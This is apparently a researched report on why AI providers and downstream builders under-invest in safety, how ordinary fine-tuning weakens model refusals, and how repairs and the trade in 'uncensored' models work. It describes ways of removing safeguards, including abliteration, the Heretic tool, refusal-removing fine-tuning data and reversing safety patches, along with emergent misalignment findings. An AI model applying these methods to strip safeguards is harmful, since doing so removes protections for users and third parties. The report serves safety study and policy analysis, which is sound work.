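The provider, however, may invest less than would be best for the industry. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $300 and save each of five builders $100. The builders would save $500 in total, but if the provider can recover only half of that in fees, it gets $250 and doesn't make the improvement. The builders would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that goes to the other four. Tsoy also finds that providers invest more when they charge a flat subscription than when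 they charge by the token, as they do for ordinary API access.

### Why only one game backfires

In Tsoy's game, a minimum safety requirement has no effect if it is below the builders' own target, such as a minimum of 8 when the target is 10. A minimum of 12 raises safety to at least 12, and the provider does not cut its own investment in response. The main danger is that a very strict minimum makes the model so expensive that builders stop using it or the provider leaves the market.

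Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of simplified cost curves and to their not directly modeling competition and bargaining over fees. In the game with backfiring, each unit of safety earns the builder the same amount but costs more than the last, so the builder does a fixed amount of safety work. If the provider does less, the finished product is less safe and the provider loses revenue. A safety floor removes this penalty by forcing the builder to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, each unit costs the builder the same amount but brings a smaller gain than the last, so the builder aims for a fixed level of safety. It makes up any shortfall with or without a rule, so a floor below its target gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

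The timing of the deal also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider and builder agree on their shares before either invests, so the provider can invest less without reducing its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing. By then the builder can see how much work remains, and it will pay less for a model that needs more.

A firm that gives its only programmer one week for safety work is more like the builder that does a fixed amount, while a bank that will not launch a chatbot until it passes a set test is more like the builder in Tsoy's model. Neither paper can show which kind of builder is more common, so it would be rash to use either one to predict the effect of a real rule.

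### Builders that remove safety

The first game requires *s*₁ ≥ *s*₀ and the second does not allow *k* to be negative, so in both games a builder cannot make the model less safe. Real builders, however, can remove safety by fine-tuning. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), this leaves most of a model's abilities intact, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

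Even without the limit, these builders would have no reason to remove safeguards in either game. Customers in the first game pay more for safety. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, so builders cannot lose customers to over-refusal.

A small change to the first game reverses its result. Suppose a companion app's customers want fewer restrictions, so that each unit of safety lowers its revenue by 0.8. The app keeps half of its revenue, so it gains 0.4 for each unit it removes. If removing safety costs as much as adding it did in the earlier example, the app removes 0.2 of the 0.5 units it received. If removal costs a fifth as much, the app would like to remove a full unit, so it removes all 0.5. How far safety falls depends on what customers want and what removal costs, and the published games make assumptions about both that favour safety.

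### Accidents that cost the builder little

The builders in Tsoy's model invest in safety because they pay for accidents, but many real builders could not pay for a serious one. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets, so a $100,000 judgment deters a firm with $30,000 no more than a $30,000 judgment would. If the law makes firms pay for every accident they cause, firms with few enough assets take no care, and the others take more care the more assets they have. A negligence rule works better because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so even a firm that could not pay the full damages may choose to be careful.

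In Tsoy's terms, a builder that could pay only a quarter of the damages and had no reputation to protect would behave like the one whose target fell from 10 to 5. It would probably not buy insurance voluntarily either. If Shavell's firm insured itself for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI and notes that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms behave this way.

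Even a rich builder may avoid paying for harm that nobody can trace to its product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many such harms fall on third parties. For example, a person whose face appears in a sexual image made without consent is usually not a customer of the app that made it, so they cannot punish the app by leaving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the effort companies put into checking their systems approaches zero as the share of the harm they pay for approaches zero.

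In Tsoy's model, if the law moves part of the builder's liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and profits and safety stay the same as before. This holds only if the builder could have paid the damages itself. If the builder is nearly broke and the provider is rich, moving liability gives the provider a reason to prevent accidents the builder would have ignored.

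Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data, such as bad advice about a booking. Help with a biological weapon falls outside this analysis because it might happen once and cause damage far beyond any builder's assets. The finding that competition encourages safety investment is therefore weak evidence about the harms that worry people most.

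### When removing safeguards pays

Removing a safeguard is profitable only if the extra revenue exceeds the sum of the expected liability, the profit lost when customers leave, and the expected cost of losing access to the model.

The extra revenue should exclude the cost of serving the new customers and any sales that a milder change could have won. For the garden-machinery shop, it is close to zero. Expected liability is the added chance of a judgment multiplied by the damages or by everything the builder has to lose, whichever is less.

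The threat of losing customers matters more to a builder with more profit to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) found that when no court enforces a firm's promises about quality, the firm keeps them only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that expects to earn $10,000 a year above its costs forever has $200,000 to lose. In their model, a firm in a perfectly competitive market earns nothing above its costs, so it always cheats, even if every customer finds out. This view of competition is more pessimistic than Tsoy's. The threat of losing customers also encourages only the qualities that customers want. If they prefer a chatbot without safeguards, the builder risks losing them by keeping the safeguards.

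To see how the terms combine, imagine a companion app that would earn an extra $20,000 a month by removing its safeguards. Doing so adds a 0.5% chance each month of a $5 million judgment, for an expected liability of $25,000. If the company has only $1 million to lose, including the value of its future profits, the expected liability is $5,000. Departing customers cost it $4,000 a month. If it uses a provider's API, there is also a 10% chance each month that the provider closes its account, which would cost it $100,000 while it moved to another model. That adds $10,000. The total monthly costs are:

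| | Uses an API | Runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $5 million | $39,000 | $29,000 |
| Has $1 million to lose | $19,000 | $9,000 |

Removal is profitable only for the smaller company (bottom row). It gains only $1,000 a month on the API, and a slightly more watchful provider would deter it. With downloaded weights, it gains $11,000 a month. The expected harm is $25,000 a month in all four cases, but the smaller company bears only a fifth of it.

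The numbers are invented, but they show which builders to worry about: those with few assets, customers who want fewer restrictions, and a model that nobody can take away. A model can't be taken away once its provider releases the weights, and incentives affect that decision too. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, modelled laws that exempt open-source models from some duties, as the EU's AI Act does. They found that where the law sets the threshold for "open source" can significantly change how a provider releases its model.

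A builder can also lose safety without making this calculation. Suppose one of Tsoy's builders has a safety target of 10 and receives a model that contributes 7. It adds 3 and believes it has reached the target. If its ordinary fine-tuning has destroyed 4 of the original 7, the product's safety is only 6. The builder was already willing to pay for the full 10, so larger fines would help only if they led it to test the model after fine-tuning.

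## How fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what repair costs

A builder can unintentionally undo part of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ordinary data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to identify the fully harmful answers.

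Openly harmful training data did the most damage. Ten examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% in Llama, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but gave the model a new identity as an assistant that always obeys, raised the share to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama. Benign data did less damage. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. A similar collection called Dolly had about the same effect.

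Only the benign data resembles what the garden-machinery shop would use. Both models are also long out of date, so an estimate of the effect's size today has to come from newer work.

### Differences between methods and models

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, the largest comparison of low-compute fine-tuning methods, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found milder effects. They trained four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on about 20,800 harmless conversations. Two of their four methods, LoRA and IA³, are adapters, which add a few trained numbers inside the model's layers. The other two, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, train a short run of artificial tokens that the software places before every request. The researchers discarded 29 of their 264 models because they had broken down or could no longer hold a conversation.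 They tested the remaining 235 on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had compiled.

On average, the share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, but the effect varied by fine-tuning method. P-Tuning made models less safe in all eleven categories of harm and Prompt-Tuning did so in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each improved safety in six.

The effect also varied by model. Gemma's safety fell the most, with losses in every category, while Qwen improved slightly and Llama barely changed. Mistral was the most erratic, but it started with only 55% safe answers, against 94% for Llama, because its developer had released it without specific safety training. Mistral may therefore improve and still be a model that few people would call safe. Protections against requests about child abuse and adult content were among the strongest at the start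 but weakened by some of the largest amounts, which an overall score could easily hide.

Taraghi and colleagues then trained 96 more models on programming exercises. Safety fell significantly compared with the original models, though not significantly more than in matching runs on conversations. The models trained with adapters again stayed closer to where they had started.

LoRA, one of the less damaging methods, is also the most common among publicly shared models. The researchers collected the records of 834,963 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found 49,982 with readable settings for low-cost fine-tuning. Of these, 48,007 (about 96%) used LoRA, and about 2% used Prompt-Tuning or P-Tuning. But these counts cover only uploaded models, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own chatbot has little reason to upload the result.

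Fine-tuning with LoRA can still seriously weaken refusals. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Those 84 included all 18 versions with fully retrained weights and 66 of the 120 LoRA versions. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, while its nine weakened LoRA versions complied with between 34% and 59%.

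The type of training data made a large difference. In the main experiment, with seven models, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18 of 21, and on a collection of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions weakened them in only 3 of 42 runs, all with the same model. The shop's exchanges with customers look more like Alpaca than like exam questions, so the shop probably belongs in the riskier group.

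Cao and colleagues found much more damage from LoRA than Taraghi and colleagues did, and the reason is unclear. The training data may explain the difference. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with the same low learning rate as most of Taraghi's runs (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). But they trained on Alpaca and Dolly, and both of their open-weight models became substantially more harmful. Training settings may also explain it. Cao and Taraghi both used the same kind of programming data, yet LoRA did little harm in Taraghi's runs and weakened safety in most of Cao's, where the learning rate was ten times higher and the add-on was larger. The studies also used different models, requests and judges. Until someone separates these causes, a builder can't assume that LoRA is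 safe because it is popular.

Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its harmful answers increased far less than after fine-tuning on the original answers. This ruled out the process of training alone as the cause of the damage, which seems to come from teaching the model to answer in ways that are new to it.

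### What changes inside the model

A fine-tuned model might answer more harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but refuses less often. Refusal counts look the same in either case, so Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the two apart.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises. For each original model, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns one of these lists into a score for whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning had erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the probe would have stopped working.

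They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that chat software adds after every request, just before the model begins its answer.

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well in all 138 versions as it had in the originals, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. The probe's readings for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones, which had stayed the same. With its original cutoff, the probe now missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests at this point.

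One request asked Llama-3.1-8B for instructions on robbing a bank. The request was scored just before the model's answer, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. In the original model it scored 1.02, and the model refused. After training on Alpaca it scored 0.52, and the model began to set out a plan. After training on mathematics problems it scored 1.01, and the model still refused.

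Across all the versions, models that had begun to answer a larger number of harmful requests tended to have lost more of this late separation (a correlation of −0.87). This does not prove that losing the separation causes models to stop refusing. As Cao and colleagues point out, a probe shows what information the numbers contain, and the model may not use that information. But the result makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation.

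*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. After benign fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B still clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but its general tendency to comply had increased. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found that the internal structure associated with refusing itself shifts during training, and that attacks succeed more often as it shifts. This was shown with ten harmful examples, so ordinary business data may have a weaker or different effect.

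A fine-tuned model that had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would have to be taught the distinction again. A much smaller correction may be enough if the model can still tell them apart and has only become less likely to refuse the harmful ones.

### Training away unwanted refusals

The experiments described so far used data unrelated to refusals. A paying builder often has a more specific aim. The garden shop, for example, wants its chatbot to explain how to sharpen a hedge trimmer's blades instead of refusing, and the obvious training data is a set of such questions with helpful answers.

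In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) investigated when this kind of training spreads to requests that the model should refuse. They rewrote harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, kept the original harmless answers, and trained the model on the pairs. A safety classifier flagged none of the 1,000 examples. Even so, the average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one set of harmful requests rose to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary benign data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

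One of the two conditions necessary for the effect to spread was that the model initially refused many of the training examples. In matched experiments with identical answers, training produced harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 when the original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the examples, respectively.

The examples also had to lack an obvious common feature. In one run, the model originally refused 94% of the training requests, but an obvious pattern distinguished them from other requests. Training apparently taught the model a narrow exception for that pattern, and afterwards it still refused 95% of harmful requests. In another run, the training requests had no such pattern. The model originally refused 91% of them, but after training it refused only 31% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the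 gap is very large.

The number of such examples matters too. The model failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests when a tenth of its 1,000 training examples were of this kind, and 94% when all of them were. Most of the increase came after their share passed 70%. These percentages overstate the harm somewhat, because any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a failure, even if it was useless. The answers from the model with the 94% failure rate averaged 2.47 out of 5 for harmfulness.

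Wang and colleagues constructed this data to provoke refusals, and a real builder's log of complaints would look different. If their two conditions carry over, the garden shop may be fairly safe. Its unwanted refusals all concern blades, fuel and motors, so the model could learn that those subjects are fine. A general assistant or a companion app would collect requests on every subject, with nothing in common except that the model had refused them, so training on those looks much more like the dangerous case.

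Fine-tuning on bad material can even make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. In a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, and largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples. These findings matter for builders whose data is full of mistakes.

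### An exception, and some unreliable measurements

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, on the same versions of Alpaca and Dolly that Qi and colleagues had used. In clear contrast to the other results, the model became safer on average, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had become several times more harmful when fine-tuned on them two years earlier.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI had added protections. Each job's log recorded that the company checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. Because outsiders can't see what else happens during such a job, Fraser and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning. They also found that some of the remaining harmful answers got worse. When asked for hateful text, the version trained on Dolly produced death threats and crude sexual insults, which the original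 model had not done.

The same study found that how much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. After the same training on the same data, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues found a median spread of 5 percentage points between three seeds, and a maximum of 26. For 4 of their 40 combinations of model and data, refusals weakened by more than 10 points with some seeds but not with others. A builder that retrains its chatbot on next month's emails therefore can't rely on an earlier safety test.

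In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A judge model, which can itself make errors, flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean answers to harmful requests and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's, but detected no change in English. The Korean increase was just as large when the training data contained no Korean, so a company that tests only in English, or only in the languages it trained on, could miss the increase.

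They then gave samples of the Korean answers to native speakers without revealing which model had written them. Three outside readers each found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge model had reported. One of the authors, also reading blind, found none. After fine-tuning, the judge model also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the answers to harmless requests, so it was apparently reacting partly to a change in style.

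A before-and-after comparison does not cancel this error. Still, the error does not easily explain the large increases Cao and colleagues found, especially since their two judge models agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA answers.

### Fine-tuned models that people have published

All these researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published, which bears more directly on what builders do. Its main comparison covers twelve derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

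The Llama derivatives scored 50.9 out of 100 on safety, compared with 55.8 for the official chat model. The Qwen derivatives scored 64.7, slightly better than the original's 64.0. General knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 9 points in both groups. Every Qwen derivative had also become more likely to refuse harmless requests, so fine-tuning by outsiders evidently doesn't always make a model more permissive.

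These averages come from a hand-picked group of models. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four models, filtered them by keyword and documentation quality, and then chose a varied set. They deliberately included models trained on harmful data or stripped of refusals. They also counted the base version of Llama, from before it was trained as a chat assistant, as a derivative. Without it, the average safety loss in the Llama group falls from 4.9 points to about 3.1, and a single model accounts for roughly two-thirds of the remaining loss.

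The scoring was also shaky. Han and Takahashi took the majority view of three judge models, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. The audit shows that published derivatives range from 14 points less safe than the original to 18 points safer, but it can't establish how often builders weaken safeguards.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2. Given 100 direct harmful requests, the three Llama versions answered none, the medical Gemma answered one and the financial Gemma answered 21. When the harmful requests related to the model's own profession, the financial Gemma answered 72% and the others between 8% and 29%. The study compared these models with repaired copies of themselves, so it doesn't show how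 much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. The results suggest that a general list of harmful requests can miss the failures most relevant to a product.

### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest repair is to add refusals to the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that the original Tiny Aya had given to harmful requests, and added five copies of each to their 1,800 training examples. They compared this with a constrained update, which changes the training procedure instead of the data. At each training step, the software identifies and removes the part of the weight update that would undermine the model's existing refusals.

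The averages for the two seeds on which they base the comparison are as follows.

| | Korean answers to harmful requests that the judge model flagged | Refusals of harmless English requests | Training time on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 79 minutes |
| Constrained updates | 8.9% | 9.8% | 88 minutes |
| Refusals added to the data | 6.2% | 15.0% | 82 minutes |

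Adding refusals restored almost all of the lost safety and took about three minutes of extra computing, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests, as the middle column shows. Ordinary fine-tuning had reduced these unwanted refusals, which many builders would count as a benefit, and the repair raised them above the original model's rate. The harmless requests were deliberately worded to look risky, so the rates are higher than an ordinary business would see. Constrained updates restored less safety but left unwanted refusals at about the original model's rate.

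The comparison probably makes both repairs look more effective than they are. The refusals used in the repairs came from the same collection of harmful requests as the test, though not from the same questions. Nobody read the repaired models' answers, and a judge model that responds to style may score a model too highly if it has just been trained on refusal phrases. Neither repair restored the general quality lost in fine-tuning, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

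Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard is another constrained update. It locates the directions in the model's internal numbers that accompany refusals, then penalises changes along them during training, leaving the model free to learn in other directions. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, attacks succeeded about as rarely as they did on the original models, and performance on the new task remained competitive.

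### Filtering the training data

A builder could instead remove the examples that weaken safety, but ordinary content filters are little help in finding them, because they look for harmful text and benign data contains none. Zhang and colleagues' DataShield scores each example by how strongly it pushes the model's internal numbers toward compliance, then discards the highest-scoring ones. In experiments with three models, training on high-scoring examples weakened safety considerably, while training on low-scoring ones largely preserved it.

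The high-scoring examples may be exactly the ones a customer-service chatbot needs. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions, which tend to have longer answers, are more likely to weaken refusals. A company that removed its fullest, most helpful replies from the training data would preserve the model's refusals but lose much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

### Patching the model afterwards

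A builder that has already fine-tuned its model, or downloaded someone else's fine-tuned version, can try to restore refusals with a patch that requires no further training. These patches rely on the finding that a fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers compare the original model's internal numbers on the two kinds of request, find the direction that separates them, and strengthen the fine-tuned model's weights along that direction.

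Han and Takahashi's patch raised the safety score of the Llama derivatives from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8. General ability didn't change, and over-refusal got slightly worse. Finding the direction took one or two minutes on one fairly old data-centre chip, and the same patch fits every derivative of that model. But three of the Llama derivatives ended up worse overall, and a group of much larger Qwen models gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on over-refusal. Because the judge models disagreed so often, whether a score rose or fell is more trustworthy than the size of the change. Reversing the patch would weaken refusals, which is how some people make uncensored models.

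Chhabra and colleagues aimed for fewer side effects with a patch that acts mainly on inputs resembling harmful requests and leaves other inputs nearly untouched. It cut the financial Gemma's rate of harmful answers to finance-related requests from 72% to 7%, and the medical Llama's rate on medical requests from 29% to 12%. The financial Llama's rate fell only from 8.5% to 7%. Scores on professional tasks rose or fell by about 3 points at most.

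False refusals rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points, but that was measured on everyday Alpaca instructions, which rarely look dangerous. Nikkumbh and colleagues' risky-sounding requests are a harder test, and the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Some weaknesses also remained after the patch. One automated attack's success rate against the legal Llama fell from 66% to 43%.

### What a small company could afford

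The computing is cheap. Nikkumbh and colleagues did their main fine-tuning on one Apple laptop and paid $39.60 for 26 hours on rented cloud chips. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 to train on about 14,600 Alpaca examples and $37.95 for the same number of longer Dolly examples. At those rates, training on the shop's two thousand exchanges would cost between $2 and $5, and adding refusals in the proportion Nikkumbh and colleagues used would add less than a dollar.

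Access to the model's weights is a bigger constraint. Patches, constrained updates and DataShield all require it, so a builder that fine-tunes through a provider's API can't apply these methods itself. It can still add refusals to its training file, but each of those examples begins with a harmful request, so a provider that screens training files might reject them.

The shop also has little expertise in repairing models. Chhabra and colleagues had to choose different settings for each model they patched, and Han and Takahashi found that a patch can help one derivative and hurt another. The shop's only programmer would be adapting research code without knowing in advance whether the patch would help or hurt.

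That makes testing unavoidable, and testing accounts for most of the cost. Nikkumbh and colleagues advise builders to test in every language the product serves, to check harmless requests with the same judge model, and to have a native speaker read a sample without knowing which model wrote it. A builder with customers in three languages would need three such readers. Because results vary with the seed, it would also have to repeat at least the automatic tests after each retraining.

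A large bank could easily afford both the repair and the tests. A small builder might manage the repair but skip the tests, and so would not know whether the repair had worked. It would notice the extra refusals the repair caused, though, because customers complain about those. If it had fine-tuned the model to get rid of refusals, it might well conclude that the repair was the problem and remove it.

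## The trade in models with refusals removed

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails weakens the model's refusals by accident, but other people remove refusals deliberately and publish the results as "uncensored" models. Thousands of these are free to download, and builders that don't want to run one themselves can pay for access, as they would for an ordinary API.

### What abliteration does

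Abliteration is the most common method of removing refusals from models on Hugging Face, apart from copying someone else's work. When a chat model is about to refuse a request, its internal activations shift in a characteristic direction. Without that shift, it answers. Abliteration edits the model's weights to prevent the shift.

Removing a model's refusals requires no retraining, because the model already has its knowledge of chemistry or computer security from its original training, and safety training mostly changed when it withholds that knowledge. The edit also takes little computing. Heretic, a free program that automates it, can finish in a few minutes, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026).

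People also make uncensored models by fine-tuning on data without refusals, or by merging an uncensored model with another one. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested samples of uncensored models, and the models they were made from, on 55 harmful requests. Abliterated models answered 68% of the requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 12.5% for their originals. Fine-tuned models answered 78%, compared with 21% for theirs. The researchers identified refusals by searching for 227 stock phrases, so a useless answer could count as compliance.

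*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. A judge model classified the answers, and it agreed with the author's own labels on 99.7% of 300 answers. The modified and unmodified models weren't matched pairs, so some of the gap may come from differences between the underlying models. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, which suggests that losing their refusals had not broken them.

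### From producers to applications

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs traced how these models reach users. It searched Hugging Face for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, using English, Chinese and Japanese terms, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. About 30% were false hits. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, and some merged models and harmful training datasets.

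A producer takes an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uploads the result. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model. Over the whole period, 57% of the uploads descended from Western models, mostly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share rose from 1% in early 2024 to near half in spring 2025 and has stayed there since. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, since the busiest producers show no general preference for Chinese models.

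A repackager then compresses the model, storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary laptop or graphics card. Only 24% of producers also repackage, and repackaging is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and the largest, mradermacher, made 36%. It takes requests from the public and has handled roughly 3,000 discussions about them.

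Developers often get the compressed model from a registry such as Ollama, whose software fetches and runs a model with one command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of them, and a direct download from Hugging Face in 14%. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama carries it by default. General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing tools 16%. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

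Until November 2025, producers needed some understanding of a model's internals to remove its refusals. Heretic, a tool released that month, reduced the job to one command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole rise. It produced 54% of the new models in early 2026. If that share held for the full four and a half months, other methods produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of the method used. Output may also have already been growing.

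It is less clear that more models led to more applications. Developers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama becoming more mature. If that is right, builders' choices depend more on how easily they can integrate a model than on how many models there are.

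### Copies that outlast their source

If Hugging Face deletes an uncensored model, repackaged copies keep working because each contains a full set of weights. Each original has an average of 2.4 such copies, usually under other people's accounts. More copies remain on other sites and on the computers of people who have downloaded the model. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models they had identified, a third of the total, on at least one of five other hosting platforms.

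The number of copies per original varies widely around the average. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which other accounts repackaged about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. The remaining originals average just under two copies, and some presumably have none. Deleting a popular model therefore does very little to remove it from public view, though deleting an obscure one may well succeed.

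Action against repackagers would reach more copies at once, since three accounts made half of them. Triangle104, the second-largest, has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it published there. 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere but doesn't count them. Another repackager could redo the work from any surviving original. Such deletions probably make uncensored models harder to find for a while without ending the supply.

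### How far to trust the counts

The 25% figure for malicious applications is weak. A language model assigned the labels in a single pass, nobody checked a sample by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure the error rate. The study also had no category for harmless applications. It labelled the other 75% "ambiguous", on the grounds that they could serve either purpose, and a tool for summarising documents could easily get that label.

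Lin and colleagues had two security professionals examine 229 GitHub applications that ran on uncensored models. The professionals judged most benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 offered roleplay or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. 10a Labs' definition of malicious centred instead on hacking, fraud and malware, so the two teams disagree about what counts as malicious as well as how common it is.

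Most of the applications are also tiny. GitHub users mark projects they like with a star, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars between them, an average of seven each. Companies rarely publish the code of their products, so the count of applications mostly covers public work by hobbyists and small developers. It could miss a business that runs an uncensored model behind its website.

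The two earlier surveys give similar totals, but for different reasons.

| Survey | Data up to | Method | Uploads counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Software inferred each model's status from related models and datasets | 11,598 | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 | Keywords such as "roleplay" can catch ordinary models |
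| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then sorting by GPT-5 | 12,360, including 178 datasets | No human check of the sorting |

The most downloaded "uncensored" model in Lin and colleagues' survey is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with about 20 million downloads. Mistral itself released the model without moderation, so builders did not erode its safety. The survey's findings are closer to those of 10a Labs on the role of copying, since about three-quarters of the uploads it covered were compressed versions of other uncensored models.

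The uploads that Sokhansanj's survey tracked had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Uploads from five accounts received 60.6% of those downloads. The number of users is smaller than the number of downloads, because Hugging Face counts repeat downloads by the same person.

Sokhansanj reports that uploads labelled as compressed received only 10.1% of downloads, which seems to contradict 10a Labs' view that repackaging is what makes a model usable. But mradermacher, which is mainly a repackager, received 21.5% on its own. The most likely explanation is that many compressed files carry no label, in which case the 10.1% figure is far too low.

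### Websites that charge for access

Most GitHub projects are free, so evidence of commercial use has to come from other sources. Lin and colleagues also searched directories of AI tools and confirmed 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual roleplay, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling, with some offering more than one. About 71% charged money, through credits or subscriptions. Nearly half used at least one model whose licence restricted commercial use.

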